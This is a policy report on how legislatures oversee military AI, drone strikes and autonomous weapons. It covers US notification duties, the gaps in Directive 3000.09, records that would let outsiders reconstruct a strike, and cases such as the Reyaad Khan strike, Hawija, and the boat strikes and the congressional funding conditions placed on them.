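The political scientist Michael Colaresi is more optimistic about secrecy. In *Democracy Declassified*, he describes a "secrecy dilemma" in which a democracy needs to hide some information from its rivals, but citizens cannot tell whether officials are using secrecy to protect a military plan or to conceal corruption and incompetence. He proposes institutions strong enough to expose the secrets afterwards, including legislatures with powers to investigate, freedom-of-information laws that cover national security, and a free press. Officials who expect to be scrutinised years later have a reason to behave well now, which gives the public a reason to trust them in the meantime.

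Colaresi draws on historical cases to argue that the executive's control over classification contributed to Watergate and to domestic spying and repression in France, Norway and Canada. He also compares democracies statistically and finds that those with stronger national security oversight have been more successful in international disputes. This undermines the claim that oversight makes a country weak, though countries with strong oversight may have other advantages that help explain their success. The finding is less useful as evidence about ethical conduct, because a government can win a dispute while killing civilians unlawfully.

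American history offers more direct evidence that governments can release more than they usually admit. In the 1970s the Senate's Church Committee investigated the executive's secret activities and produced a report of more than a thousand pages, and Congress passed a law on foreign intelligence surveillance. More recently, Congress required the executive to review important opinions of the secret court that supervises such surveillance for possible declassification. Patel says the published versions, though partly redacted, have shown the public how some programmes operate and whether agencies followed the rules.

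Delay does more harm with weapons, since a faulty targeting system may go on killing people until somebody opens the files. Delay may also leave investigators with little to examine. They can still read a memo from 1975, but if engineers update a model every week and keep only the latest version, nobody can examine the version used in a particular strike. Disclosure after ten years therefore depends on someone deciding to preserve the software on the day it is used.

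AI may soon affect secrecy as well as targeting. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that will use AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). In a memo, the Pentagon blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction". Faster declassification would help overseers. But if software recommends keeping a strike report secret, officials may be no better able to explain why it was withheld than why the target was chosen.

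### Reading a test report

Legislators with full access can still misread what they receive. Suppose software examines the records of 100,000 men in a city, of whom 2,000 are militants. It correctly marks 90 per cent of the militants and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the civilians as militants.

| | Militants | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as militants | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not marked | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
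| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The software classifies 94,900 of the 100,000 men correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. Yet 73 per cent of the men it marks as militants are civilians, because civilians greatly outnumber militants in the city. A legislator told that the software is 95 per cent accurate should ask what share of the marked people were militants, and whether the test population had the same mix of people as the places where the military will use the software.

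The number of trials matters as well. If a weapon completes 50 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take roughly 3,000 trials without a failure. A legislator also needs to know whether soldiers are using the version that the testers examined, and what the test conditions were, since Maven's accuracy at recognising tanks fell by half in snow. Finally, someone had to decide which answers were correct. If analysts labelled a civilian as a militant, software that did the same would have been marked correct.

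Legislators can ask these questions without a computer science degree, but they need staff who know to ask them and can recognise an evasive answer. Deeks lists thin staffing and limited expertise among the obstacles Congress already faces. The White House memorandum directs agencies to use special hiring and pay rules to recruit AI specialists, and orders the creation of a reserve of outside experts to assist them. This should improve the military's judgement, but unless Congress also hires specialists, it will leave legislators more dependent on the people they are supposed to question.

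Technical advisers with security clearance could read the raw test results instead of a summary, and test the software on cases its manufacturer has never seen. They could also tell committee members before a hearing which figures are missing. The GAO, Congress's auditor, could do some of this work, and it has already exposed the shortage of staff in the Pentagon's office for responsible AI. Deeks has also suggested an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive that has access to classified information. Patel thinks such a board is critical but would need a much wider mission and more resources. She also wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for internal watchdogs and have the watchdogs report directly to its committees.

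Many people with the necessary skills will have worked for the firms or agencies they examine, or hope to later. Committees would need rules on conflicts of interest, and would benefit from hiring some advisers from universities.

### Systems that the definitions leave out

Experts can examine only the systems submitted to them. Software that is separate from a weapon and only proposes targets falls outside Directive 3000.09, so it needs neither a senior review nor a waiver. The law described in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* therefore does not require the Pentagon to report it to Congress. The military could truthfully tell a committee that it had used no autonomous weapons in a campaign in which software proposed thousands of targets.

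There is a reasonable case for treating autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide targeting into setting objectives, finding targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the attack, and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons operate only during the attack, when a false identification can kill someone immediately. Decision-support systems are used more widely, but their mistakes do harm only if people act on them. This difference shrinks when the human becomes a "passive approver". Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, add that the software shapes the choice before the human sees it.

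*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out that there is no agreed test of full autonomy, even for weapons. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer says that a human operator carries out its strikes. Just Security discusses this case and that of the American Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission alone. Their manufacturer's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. An inspector who examined only the hardware could therefore misclassify a weapon, so inspectors would also need to see the settings and orders in force at the time.

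The Pentagon's term "specific target group" is also unclear once the targets move. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one under the original order, or would then be selecting new targets themselves. A report that classed the attack as semi-autonomous would hide this question from an overseer.

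CSIS wants to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover software that directs a swarm by itself, but might not cover software that presents each target to a person for approval, because a human still intervenes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would address that gap by adding rules for decision-support systems to the directive, including a mandatory legal review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, in Just Security, is more cautious, but agrees that it is unclear where AI agents that plan operations belong.

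The purpose of the rule should determine which software it covers. If all software that influences an attack counted as a weapon, the three senior officials might have to approve mapping tools. Requiring a record from any software that helps choose a target would be much less burdensome, and the requirement would apply whether the Pentagon called the software a weapon, a database or an assistant.

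### A record that would let an outsider reconstruct an attack

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how such software might work. It gives an analyst a ranked list of targets, with the sources, confidence level and estimated civilian harm for each. The analyst chooses one and asks for ways to attack it. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for an option that uses only aircraft already nearby. The available bomb has a larger blast radius, so the software revises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh that harm against the risk of losing the target.

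Suppose they approve the strike with a revised estimate of three civilian deaths, but twelve civilians die. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need at least the following.

| Part of the record | Contents | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The images, intercepts and other data that the software used, with their dates and sources | The picture of the building was three weeks old |
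| Software version | A working copy of the model, with its settings and instructions | Testers and lawyers had approved an earlier version |
| Recommendation | Each list and option as it appeared on the screen, including both estimates of harm | The screen did not display the larger blast radius clearly |
| Human changes | Every edit, rejection and override, with the person responsible and the reason | Someone had lowered the level of confidence required for a target |
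| Time taken | When each person opened each item and made a decision | The lawyer approved the strike before the revised estimate arrived |
| Outcome | The point of impact, footage from before and after, and later reports of deaths | Similar estimates had been too low in earlier strikes |

The software should create most of this record automatically during the attack, since people who write it up afterwards may leave out whatever embarrasses them. A copy should go immediately to someone outside the unit, with a digital seal that reveals later changes. The military should also keep records of the targets that people rejected, since these are needed to calculate a rejection rate.

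Several organisations have asked for parts of such a record. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want logs, a readable account of the software's reasoning, and a named individual accountable for each attack. The campaign group Article 36 wants states to disclose their AI targeting functions and any harm these cause. Responsible Statecraft has published a proposal, modelled on aviation rules, for independent investigators with binding rights of access. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require records of target selection and a central collection of failures and near misses.

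### What the record would leave out

A complete record might show that the building rose from fortieth to second on the list after the software received an intercepted phone call, but it would not explain why the call mattered so much. With a working copy of the software, an investigator could remove the call, run the program again and see whether the building dropped. A drop would be good evidence that the call affected the ranking, but it would not show how the network interpreted the call. The software's written reasoning could help, although it might be one of the made-up explanations Deeks warns about.

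The record would also show little about what people were thinking. It could show that a lawyer had the file open for ten minutes, but not whether the lawyer studied it or spent the time on the phone. If the commander said in the corridor that the strike had to happen that night, the record would not include the conversation.

A log can accurately record false information. If an informer lied about who lived in a targeted building, the log would preserve the lie. If no sensor detected a family in the basement, the family would be missing from the recorded inputs, and perhaps from footage of the rubble too. An entry of zero civilian deaths may therefore mean only that nobody found any. Even with the correct number of deaths, an investigator would have to judge whether the commander should have expected those deaths and whether the target was worth the risk.

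Only people with clearance could read the full record, since it would reveal sources and sensor capabilities. But in most cases a government could safely publish some of it, such as whether software had proposed the target, how long people spent reviewing the target, whether lawyers had approved that version of the software, and how many deaths the military had expected. The victims' relatives would have to trust whoever had read the rest.

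## What legislatures must be told about weapons and strikes

Legislators with security clearance can read records that a government will not publish. They sit outside the chain of command, and they can change the law or the budget. But they can't ask about a strike or a weapon they have never heard of. Legal notification duties address this by requiring a government to tell a legislative body about a weapon, waiver or operation within a set time. The United States has several such duties, while Britain relies mostly on custom and on ministers' willingness to explain themselves.

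### The American duties

Five reporting duties matter most for armed drones and autonomous weapons. In the table, "defence committees" means the House and Senate Armed Services and Appropriations committees.

| What triggers notice | Who receives it | How soon | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president approves a covert action | The intelligence committees of both houses, or only their senior members and the party leaders in exceptional cases | Before the action begins, although the president may sometimes delay | No |
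| The armed forces carry out a "sensitive military operation", such as a strike on a specific person | The defence committees | Within 48 hours after the operation | No |
| The Pentagon changes Directive 3000.09 | The defence committees | Within 30 days | No duty to publish |
| The annual report on lethal autonomous weapons falls due | The defence committees | By 31 December each year from 2025 to 2029 | Unclassified, with an optional secret annex, but no duty to publish |
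| An official waives a review under Directive 3000.09 | The defence committees | Within 30 days | Unclassified, with an optional secret annex, but no duty to publish |

An unclassified report contains no official secrets, so a committee could publish it, but may also leave it unpublished.

A covert action is an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. The CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan were covert actions. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to approve such an action in a written "finding" and report it to the intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the two party leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The president must then tell the other committee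 members that a finding exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days the president must either let them read it or explain to the eight why secrecy is still essential.

The president may also give no prior notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and give reasons for the delay. The law doesn't define "timely". Notice doesn't give the committees a veto, because the U.S. Code doesn't require their approval to start an intelligence activity. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reported that observers had described some past notifications as spoken, often cursory, and limited to the senior members of each committee and one or two of their staff.

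One finding can cover a long campaign, but the president must give further notice of any "significant undertaking" under it, and must consider the risk to life when deciding what is significant. The first strike in a new country would presumably require notice, but it is less clear that each later strike in the same area would.

The 48-hour rule applies to sensitive military operations by the armed forces. The U.S. Code defines these as lethal or capture operations against specific individuals, operations in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners, and operations to rescue people held by hostile foreign forces. Congress created the rule in December 2013, but the first version excluded theatres of major hostilities, and a later one excluded Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq by name. Congress did not remove that exclusion until December 2021, after American troops had left Afghanistan, so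 the rule did not cover the drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul that August.

Whether the rule applies depends on the kind of operation, not the weapon. A Reaper strike on a named militant requires notice, but an attack by a radar-hunting missile during a war might not, even if the missile selected its own target, because nobody aimed it at a specific individual. Under the law, the defence secretary also writes the procedures that determine what the notice must contain. A two-line message could apparently comply without mentioning that software had proposed the target or that the strike had killed a family.

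### Whether the reports on autonomous weapons have arrived

Congress added the three duties tied to Directive 3000.09 in the annual defence laws for fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The yearly report should tell the committees whether any weapon has gone through the directive's senior review, which reporters have repeatedly failed to find out. According to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments*, the report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved or refused, those that received a waiver and those still under review. It must also give the dates of approvals and waivers. The first report covers whatever earlier periods the secretary considers relevant, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

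The Pentagon's first report was due on 31 December 2025, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon delivered it, and no copy had appeared by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service described the reporting requirement in March and April 2026 without mentioning that a report had arrived. The four committees may still have received it, since the law does not require anyone to publish it. Any committee member could say whether it came. The next report is due on 31 December 2026.

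Even a complete report would leave out weapons that the services had classed as exempt from senior review, because no senior official would have decided on them. Congress partly closed this gap with the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (text in AGORA), which requires the report to also cover weapons that are undergoing legal review, have failed it or have received a waiver from it. Weapons exempt from senior review still need legal review, so they should now appear in the report while lawyers are examining them. But Congress did not make the same change to the list of approved weapons, so such a weapon would apparently drop out of the report once it passed legal review and the armed forces were free to use it.

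The 2026 law is more specific about waivers. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The duty also applies to any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon cannot escape it by renaming the policy. But the Pentagon has thirty days to send the notice. If an official had waived a review on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, the committees might not have heard of it until American and Israeli forces had attacked thousands of targets.

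The duty to report changes to the directive has similar limits. The yearly reviews that the White House ordered could produce several notices, each of which must describe and explain the change. But the Pentagon has 30 days after making a change to send the notice, so new rules can be in force before any legislator has read them. If the Pentagon is late in revising the directive, the notice is also delayed.

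A legislator who wants information sooner can ask for it by letter. In a letter about the directive's revision in June 2026, Senator Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon unit, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He asked for answers within two weeks. About a week later, he told NOTUS that he had not heard back. The Pentagon has no legal duty to answer a single senator's letter, which is a good argument for requiring such answers by statute.

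A U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require twice-yearly reports on autonomous weapons in development or in the field, and would make the Pentagon's chief tester publish standards for testing their AI components. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The House version is less detailed, and the Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the Senate rules would reach final passage. Price reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026) that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

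### Two sets of committees

Suppose two Reapers attack two houses in the same valley, one flown by the CIA as part of a covert action and the other by the Air Force against a named militant. The intelligence committees should hear about the CIA strike, while notice of the Air Force strike goes to the defence committees. Neither set of committees would automatically receive both accounts. A legislator who wanted to know how many people the United States had killed in the valley, or whether the second crew had repeated any mistake by the first, would have to combine the two accounts.

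American lawyers call the military's powers "Title 10" and those of the intelligence agencies "Title 50", after the parts of the U.S. Code that contain them. The definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities but does not define "traditional". The executive therefore has some freedom to choose which committee oversees a strike by choosing who carries it out and under which authority. A president could use this freedom to avoid a troublesome committee.

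The two are connected in some ways. The defence secretary must periodically brief the defence committees on the people and equipment assigned to sensitive operations, including military support for intelligence operations. The intelligence committees have a broad right to information about intelligence work. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) summarises this as a duty to keep them "fully and currently informed". Some senators sit on both a defence and an intelligence committee. So the division probably lets each committee treat half of a campaign as someone else's job more than it keeps individual senators uninformed.

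The gap may be wider for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy and does not bind the CIA. If the agency developed an autonomous weapon, it would not need a review or a waiver under the directive, so the three duties attached to the directive would not apply. The intelligence committees would have to rely on their general right to information and on knowing what to ask.

### The monthly reviews of CIA strikes

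The most thorough publicly known legislative scrutiny of drone strikes came from the Senate intelligence committee. From about the beginning of 2010, its staff met officials monthly to review the CIA's strikes, and they had held 35 such meetings by February 2013. At the meetings, the staff watched video of the strikes, read other strike records and asked about the strikes' legality and precision and the care crews took to avoid killing bystanders. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said it also received notice with key details shortly after each strike.

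This was a "police patrol" in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, since the staff did not wait for anyone to complain. A person who watches dozens of strikes can also see patterns that notices alone cannot show, such as crews in one area firing more readily than crews elsewhere, or the agency repeatedly describing similar-looking men as militants on thin evidence. The meetings came too late to prevent the strikes under review, but the campaign lasted for years, so there was time to correct it.

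The staff still depended on the CIA for their evidence. In February 2013 Feinstein said that figures from the executive, which the committee had done its utmost to verify, put civilian deaths in single digits in most years. Outside groups counted many more, and drone video might not settle the dispute because it can miss people inside a building. The committee also struggled to obtain the legal opinions behind the programme. The Obama administration did not let committee members read opinions on killing American citizens until the eve of John Brennan's confirmation hearing as CIA director in February 2013. A drone strike in Yemen had killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, about sixteen months earlier.

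The reviews may also have made the committee more comfortable with the agency. When the administration considered moving the drone programme to the Pentagon in 2013, Feinstein objected that the CIA had shown patience and discretion, and doubted that the military would do as well. She had seen far more of the evidence than her critics and may have been right. But the move would also have taken the programme away from her committee. Outsiders could not tell whether she was defending the CIA's good conduct or her committee's jurisdiction, because the records that might have justified her opinion were secret.

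### The killing of Reyaad Khan

Britain has no law requiring ministers to notify Parliament of a strike. Under a convention that grew out of the 2003 Iraq war, governments let the House of Commons debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. In September 2014 the Commons approved air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq. The motion expressly did not endorse strikes in Syria, which would need a separate vote. Prime Minister David Cameron told the House that if a critical national interest were at stake, he might still act first and explain afterwards.

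On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force Reaper drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had joined Islamic State, near Raqqa in Syria. The strike also killed two other men, including another Briton, Ruhul Amin. Parliament was on its summer break, and the prime minister, David Cameron, announced the strike on 7 September, the day it returned. He said that Khan had been planning attacks in Britain and that there was no other way to stop him. The defence secretary had authorised the strike as an act of self-defence, and the attorney general had advised that it was lawful. Cameron did not publish the legal advice or the intelligence.

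MPs therefore learned of the strike 17 days later from Cameron, whose government had ordered it, and could not check what he told them. Cameron could reply that he had kept his word, because he had reserved the right to act in an emergency, and that a debate beforehand would have warned Khan. The risk of warning Khan is a good reason not to hold a vote before the strike, but it is not a reason to keep the full file from a cleared committee afterwards.

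Two committees examined the case. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both houses, had no access to secret intelligence and concentrated on policy and law. Ministers had denied having a policy of "targeted killing", but the committee's May 2016 report concluded that the government was willing to use lethal force against terrorist suspects abroad as a last resort, even outside an armed conflict. The committee accepted that the Khan strike was part of the existing conflict with Islamic State, but asked the government to explain how it understood the law elsewhere, including how "imminent" an attack must be before Britain may kill to prevent it. In its reply that October, the government declined to clarify its position on force outside armed conflict.

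The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), also composed of members of both houses, can read secret material. It examined the intelligence on Khan and left the legal questions to the other committee. Cameron had declined to let it look into the military side of the operation. Its April 2017 report concluded that Khan had posed a very serious threat to Britain. But the government had refused to hand over the key submissions on which ministers had based their decision. The committee called this "profoundly disappointing" and said that without them it could not assure Parliament that it had received all the facts.

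Those submissions might have shown which alternatives officials had considered, how certain they were about the plots, how many other people they expected to kill and what they told ministers about the risks. The intelligence reports alone could establish that Khan was dangerous, but not that killing him in this way, on that day, was justified. Nobody in Parliament outside the government could assess the whole case, because the committee that could discuss the law did not see the secret material, and the committee that saw much of that material did not see how the decision was made. The Commons Defence Committee, which monitors the ministry that carried out the strike, has no statutory right to secret papers either.

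The delay also meant that MPs did not know what either inquiry would find when they voted in December 2015 to extend the air campaign to Syria. The first of these reports came out five months after the vote, and the second sixteen months after it.

### False information about Hawija

A government can also give its legislature a wrong answer, as the Dutch government did about an air strike in Iraq. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija. The explosives inside blew up, destroying much of the surrounding neighbourhood and killing, by most accounts, at least 70 civilians. The aircraft were crewed, so the case has no bearing on whether drones make strikes more likely.

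The Dutch constitution requires ministers to give members of parliament the information they request, unless doing so would conflict with the interests of the state. Three weeks after the bombing, Defence Minister Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert told parliament that she knew of no Dutch involvement in civilian deaths. Her ministry had already received an American assessment that reports of such deaths were credible. The newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS revealed the Dutch role in October 2019, and the next month her successor, Ank Bijleveld, admitted that parliament had received incorrect information. In January 2025 an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager also criticised the ministry for how it had informed parliament. Weeks later the ministry found video footage that it had said no longer existed.

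Dutch legislators used their right to question the minister, but they had no way to check the answer. The people who knew about the American assessment worked for the minister, and parliament heard only from the minister. It took journalists more than four years to correct the record.

### Why most oversight bodies cannot hear of current operations

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose a duty of notification meant to prevent the sort of secrecy seen in Britain and false assurances seen in the Netherlands. They study autonomous cyber weapons, meaning software that can launch attacks without a human approving each one. They compare six oversight bodies and ask whether each could lawfully receive a report on a particular operation while it was under way.

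| Oversight body | Right to secret information | What prevents it from hearing of a current operation |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Yes | Nothing, if it is a covert action; military operations go to other committees |
| British ISC | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must first agree that the operation is over |
| Australian intelligence committee | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, present or proposed |
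| French intelligence delegation | Yes | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| German control panel | The government must inform it, but may refuse | It covers the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian defence committee | No | It has no right to operational briefings |

Five of the six have some legal access to secret material, but Malik and colleagues found that the laws granting it often exclude current operations. They suspect that governments agreed to share secrets on condition that legislators would not second-guess an operation in progress. By their count, at most one body, the pair of American intelligence committees, could receive the notice they propose. The British law does offer other ways to get information about a particular operation, such as a request from the prime minister, but these also depend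 on the government's consent.

They propose a notice within 72 hours after someone authorises the weapon's use. It would identify the intended targets and the foreseeable harm to others, and confirm that officials had established who was responsible for the deployment and assessed proportionality. The underlying intelligence could stay secret. The committee could then question the people who carried out the assessment in a closed session and publish a censored summary. Officials can easily fake a written assurance, but several of them would find it harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning. If Dutch legislators had been able to question Hennis-Plasschaert's officials in this way, someone might have had to mention the American assessment.

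Canada offers a model for reconciling the notice with secrecy. Its committee of parliamentarians may review any national security activity unless it is still going on and the minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and the restriction ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the authorisation record at the start. The minister could still postpone the committee's questions, but someone outside the executive would already have the record. In the Khan case, the ISC would have had a dated document to follow up, even if the government had made it wait.

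The comparison of the six bodies is also useful for drones, because these laws restrict access to operations whatever the weapon. However, its account of American cyber law is incomplete. Malik and colleagues contrast the 48-hour rule for strikes on individuals with quarterly briefings on cyber operations, and conclude that no committee sees a record of each deployment. But the U.S. Code also requires notice to the defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations, and of any use of an approved cyber capability as a weapon. Congress therefore requires more notice than they suggest, although both notices come after the event.

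The proposed 72-hour deadline would add little for an ordinary drone strike. If a commander approves a strike and a crew carries it out within the hour, the existing 48-hour rule requires an earlier notice. The proposal would help more with an autonomous weapon that has a standing authorisation. If a commander allowed loitering missiles to hunt radars over a province for a month, a committee that received the order on the third day could still ask about the province's schools and airports in time to change the limits. In a war with hundreds of targets a day, nobody would have time to read a notice for each attack, so one for each weapon, area and period would be more useful.

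The proposal covers only offensive operations and exempts purely defensive AI tools, so that governments aren't discouraged from protecting their networks. A rule for weapons that kill people would need a much narrower definition of "defensive". Britain described the attack on Khan as self-defence, and if that description were enough for an exemption, a government could easily avoid notifying the legislature.

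Malik and colleagues would attach the duty to the authorisation itself. If it began only once officials had formally established who was responsible, a government could avoid it by never making that finding. They coded the six bodies themselves. Three separate runs of a language model gave the same result, that one body qualified, but they acknowledge that this does not replace a second human coder. They also know of no direct test of whether questioning officials in secret makes false notices harder to sustain.

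Notice requirements also don't settle whether legislators would take the trouble to act. The hope is that a dated notice would give them a limited duty to respond instead of an endless duty to go looking for information. The Senate staff who spent a day a month on CIA strikes regularly received such notices, but they also had a chairman who wanted the work done, which no statute can guarantee.

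## How legislatures can restrain weapons through law and money

A committee that learns of a strike still has to persuade the rest of the legislature to act. The legislature can refuse to authorise a war, pass laws that limit what the armed forces may build or do, or withhold money. In the United States, each of these usually means passing a law that the president can veto. The German government, by contrast, needs parliament's consent before it sends armed forces abroad or signs a large arms contract, so parliament can block either by voting no.

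### Authorising force

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. On 14 September 2001, three days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorised the president to use force against whoever he determined had carried out or aided the attacks, or had harboured those responsible. The House voted 420 to 1 and the Senate 98 to 0. The authorisation named no enemy or country and had no expiry date.

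Presidents of both parties have interpreted the 2001 authorisation for the use of military force broadly. Their lawyers read it as covering al-Qaeda's "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the text, and relied on it for drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia. In 2014 the Obama administration applied it to Islamic State because the group had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, although al-Qaeda had publicly disowned the group months earlier. By 2021, administrations had cited the authorisation for operations in 22 countries, according to Brown University's Costs of War project.

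Congress has found it easier to repeal war authorisations that presidents seldom need. In September 2025, the House passed a defence policy bill that included such a repeal (Shane, 2025, *House passes $893 billion defense policy bill with war powers repeal*). The final act, which President Trump signed that December, ended the 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war against Iraq but left the 2001 one in force.

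The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is supposed to stop presidents from fighting without authorisation. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" must report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress approves, the president must end their involvement within 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal. The resolution does not define hostilities, which has let presidents argue that attacks which put few Americans at risk do not count.

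The Obama administration made this argument in 2011, when American aircraft and drones were still attacking Libya after the 60 days had run out. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the campaign fell short of hostilities because the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using modest means. Koh also cited a 1975 letter in which government lawyers described hostilities as active exchanges of fire between opposing units. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department reportedly disagreed, but President Obama sided with Koh.

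The Trump administration reportedly went further in 2025. On 2 September, US forces began attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. As the 60-day limit approached, the Washington Post reported that the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had told members of Congress that the limit did not apply, because the people on the boats could not endanger American personnel. An administration official said that drones launched from distant ships were carrying out most of the strikes.

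In reply, critics point out that the House committee that worked on the resolution in 1973 wrote that it had chosen "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because the word was broader, and that it covered confrontations in which nobody had yet fired a shot. They add that the resolution's stated purpose is to make Congress and the president decide together on entering hostilities. They also argue that bombing people who cannot shoot back can still start a war, so the crew's safety is a poor reason to leave Congress out of that decision.

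Koh's argument is also a weak precedent for the boat strikes. Koh relied on all four factors in combination and said that a different mix might have changed his answer, while the later argument seems to rest almost entirely on one. The administration has also told Congress that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, a claim it needs to justify killing suspects instead of arresting them. A government lawyer could answer that "armed conflict" is a term of international law and "hostilities" a term in an American statute. That may avoid outright contradiction, but it lets a president claim the powers of war without the limit Congress placed on them.

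If the argument is right, using a weapon is less likely to require Congress's approval the better it protects its users. A fleet of autonomous aircraft could bomb a country for a year without starting the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock, as long as the enemy could not reach the people who launched it.

Congress can reject the argument, but the procedure favours the president. The 1973 resolution originally let the two houses order a withdrawal without the president's signature. A 1983 Supreme Court decision cast doubt on that method, so a binding order now generally needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep a campaign going. Trump vetoed a resolution on the war in Yemen in 2019 and another on Iran in 2020, after a Reaper drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The Senate defeated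 a resolution against the boat strikes by 51 votes to 48 in October 2025, and the House defeated another by 216 to 210 that December.

Presidents may also go to war without asking Congress. Almost five months into the war on Iran in 2026, the administration had still not sought authorisation, according to Talking Points Memo's *Hegseth Sidesteps Murkowski Question About Backdoor War Authorization*.

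### Money and the boat strikes

A president cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has not provided, and Congress has sometimes withheld money to end a war. It cut off funds for combat in Indochina from 15 August 1973. After the Battle of Mogadishu, it barred spending on most of the American operation in Somalia after 31 March 1994.

Congress is under less pressure to stop a drone campaign, because no Americans die fighting it. The campaign also needs less money, and it can run for months on aircraft, missiles and salaries that Congress has already paid for, so the president may not need to ask for more. To stop it, Congress would have to forbid the use of existing funds, and the president could veto that ban unless it was part of a larger bill he wanted.

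Providing money can even weaken Congress's position. The War Powers Resolution forbids anyone to infer authorisation from a spending law that does not expressly grant it. But in 2000 Justice Department lawyers concluded that Congress, by funding the air campaign over Kosovo, had authorised it to continue beyond 60 days. Government lawyers may therefore later treat a vote to replace used missiles as approval of the war.

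The dispute over the boat strikes shows what a smaller financial threat can achieve. The first strike killed eleven people. In September and October 2025, Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for the military orders behind the strikes, the legal opinion that justified them and a list of the groups the government was treating as enemies. They published the letters at the end of October because the committee had still not received the documents.

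A month later the Washington Post reported that US forces had carried out a second strike on the first boat, killing two men who had survived the initial attack. Legal experts interviewed for PBS News' *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (2025) said such a strike would have been a crime. The White House said the admiral in command had acted lawfully.

Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which was then nearing its final votes. The act withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the armed services committees received unedited video of the strikes and the overdue orders. In mid-December the Pentagon let members of both committees watch the video of the 2 September attack in private, but Hegseth refused to release the full recording to the public.

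A copy of a recording is more useful than a single viewing because staff can study it frame by frame, compare it with the written orders and check whether later strikes followed the same pattern. The senators do not seem to have been satisfied. In June 2026 the Senate committee proposed another restriction on Hegseth's travel money, to last until the Pentagon released information about the boat strikes and the bombing of the school in Minab, Iran (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). It would withhold 75 per cent, according to Scott (2026, *Senate Moves To Block Hegseth Travel Funds Over Iran School Strike*).

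The strikes had killed about 100 people by the time Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 18 December 2025. The total had reached at least 240 by 10 November 2026, according to *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment* (Roza, 2026). More than half of the known deaths therefore came after Congress imposed its condition.

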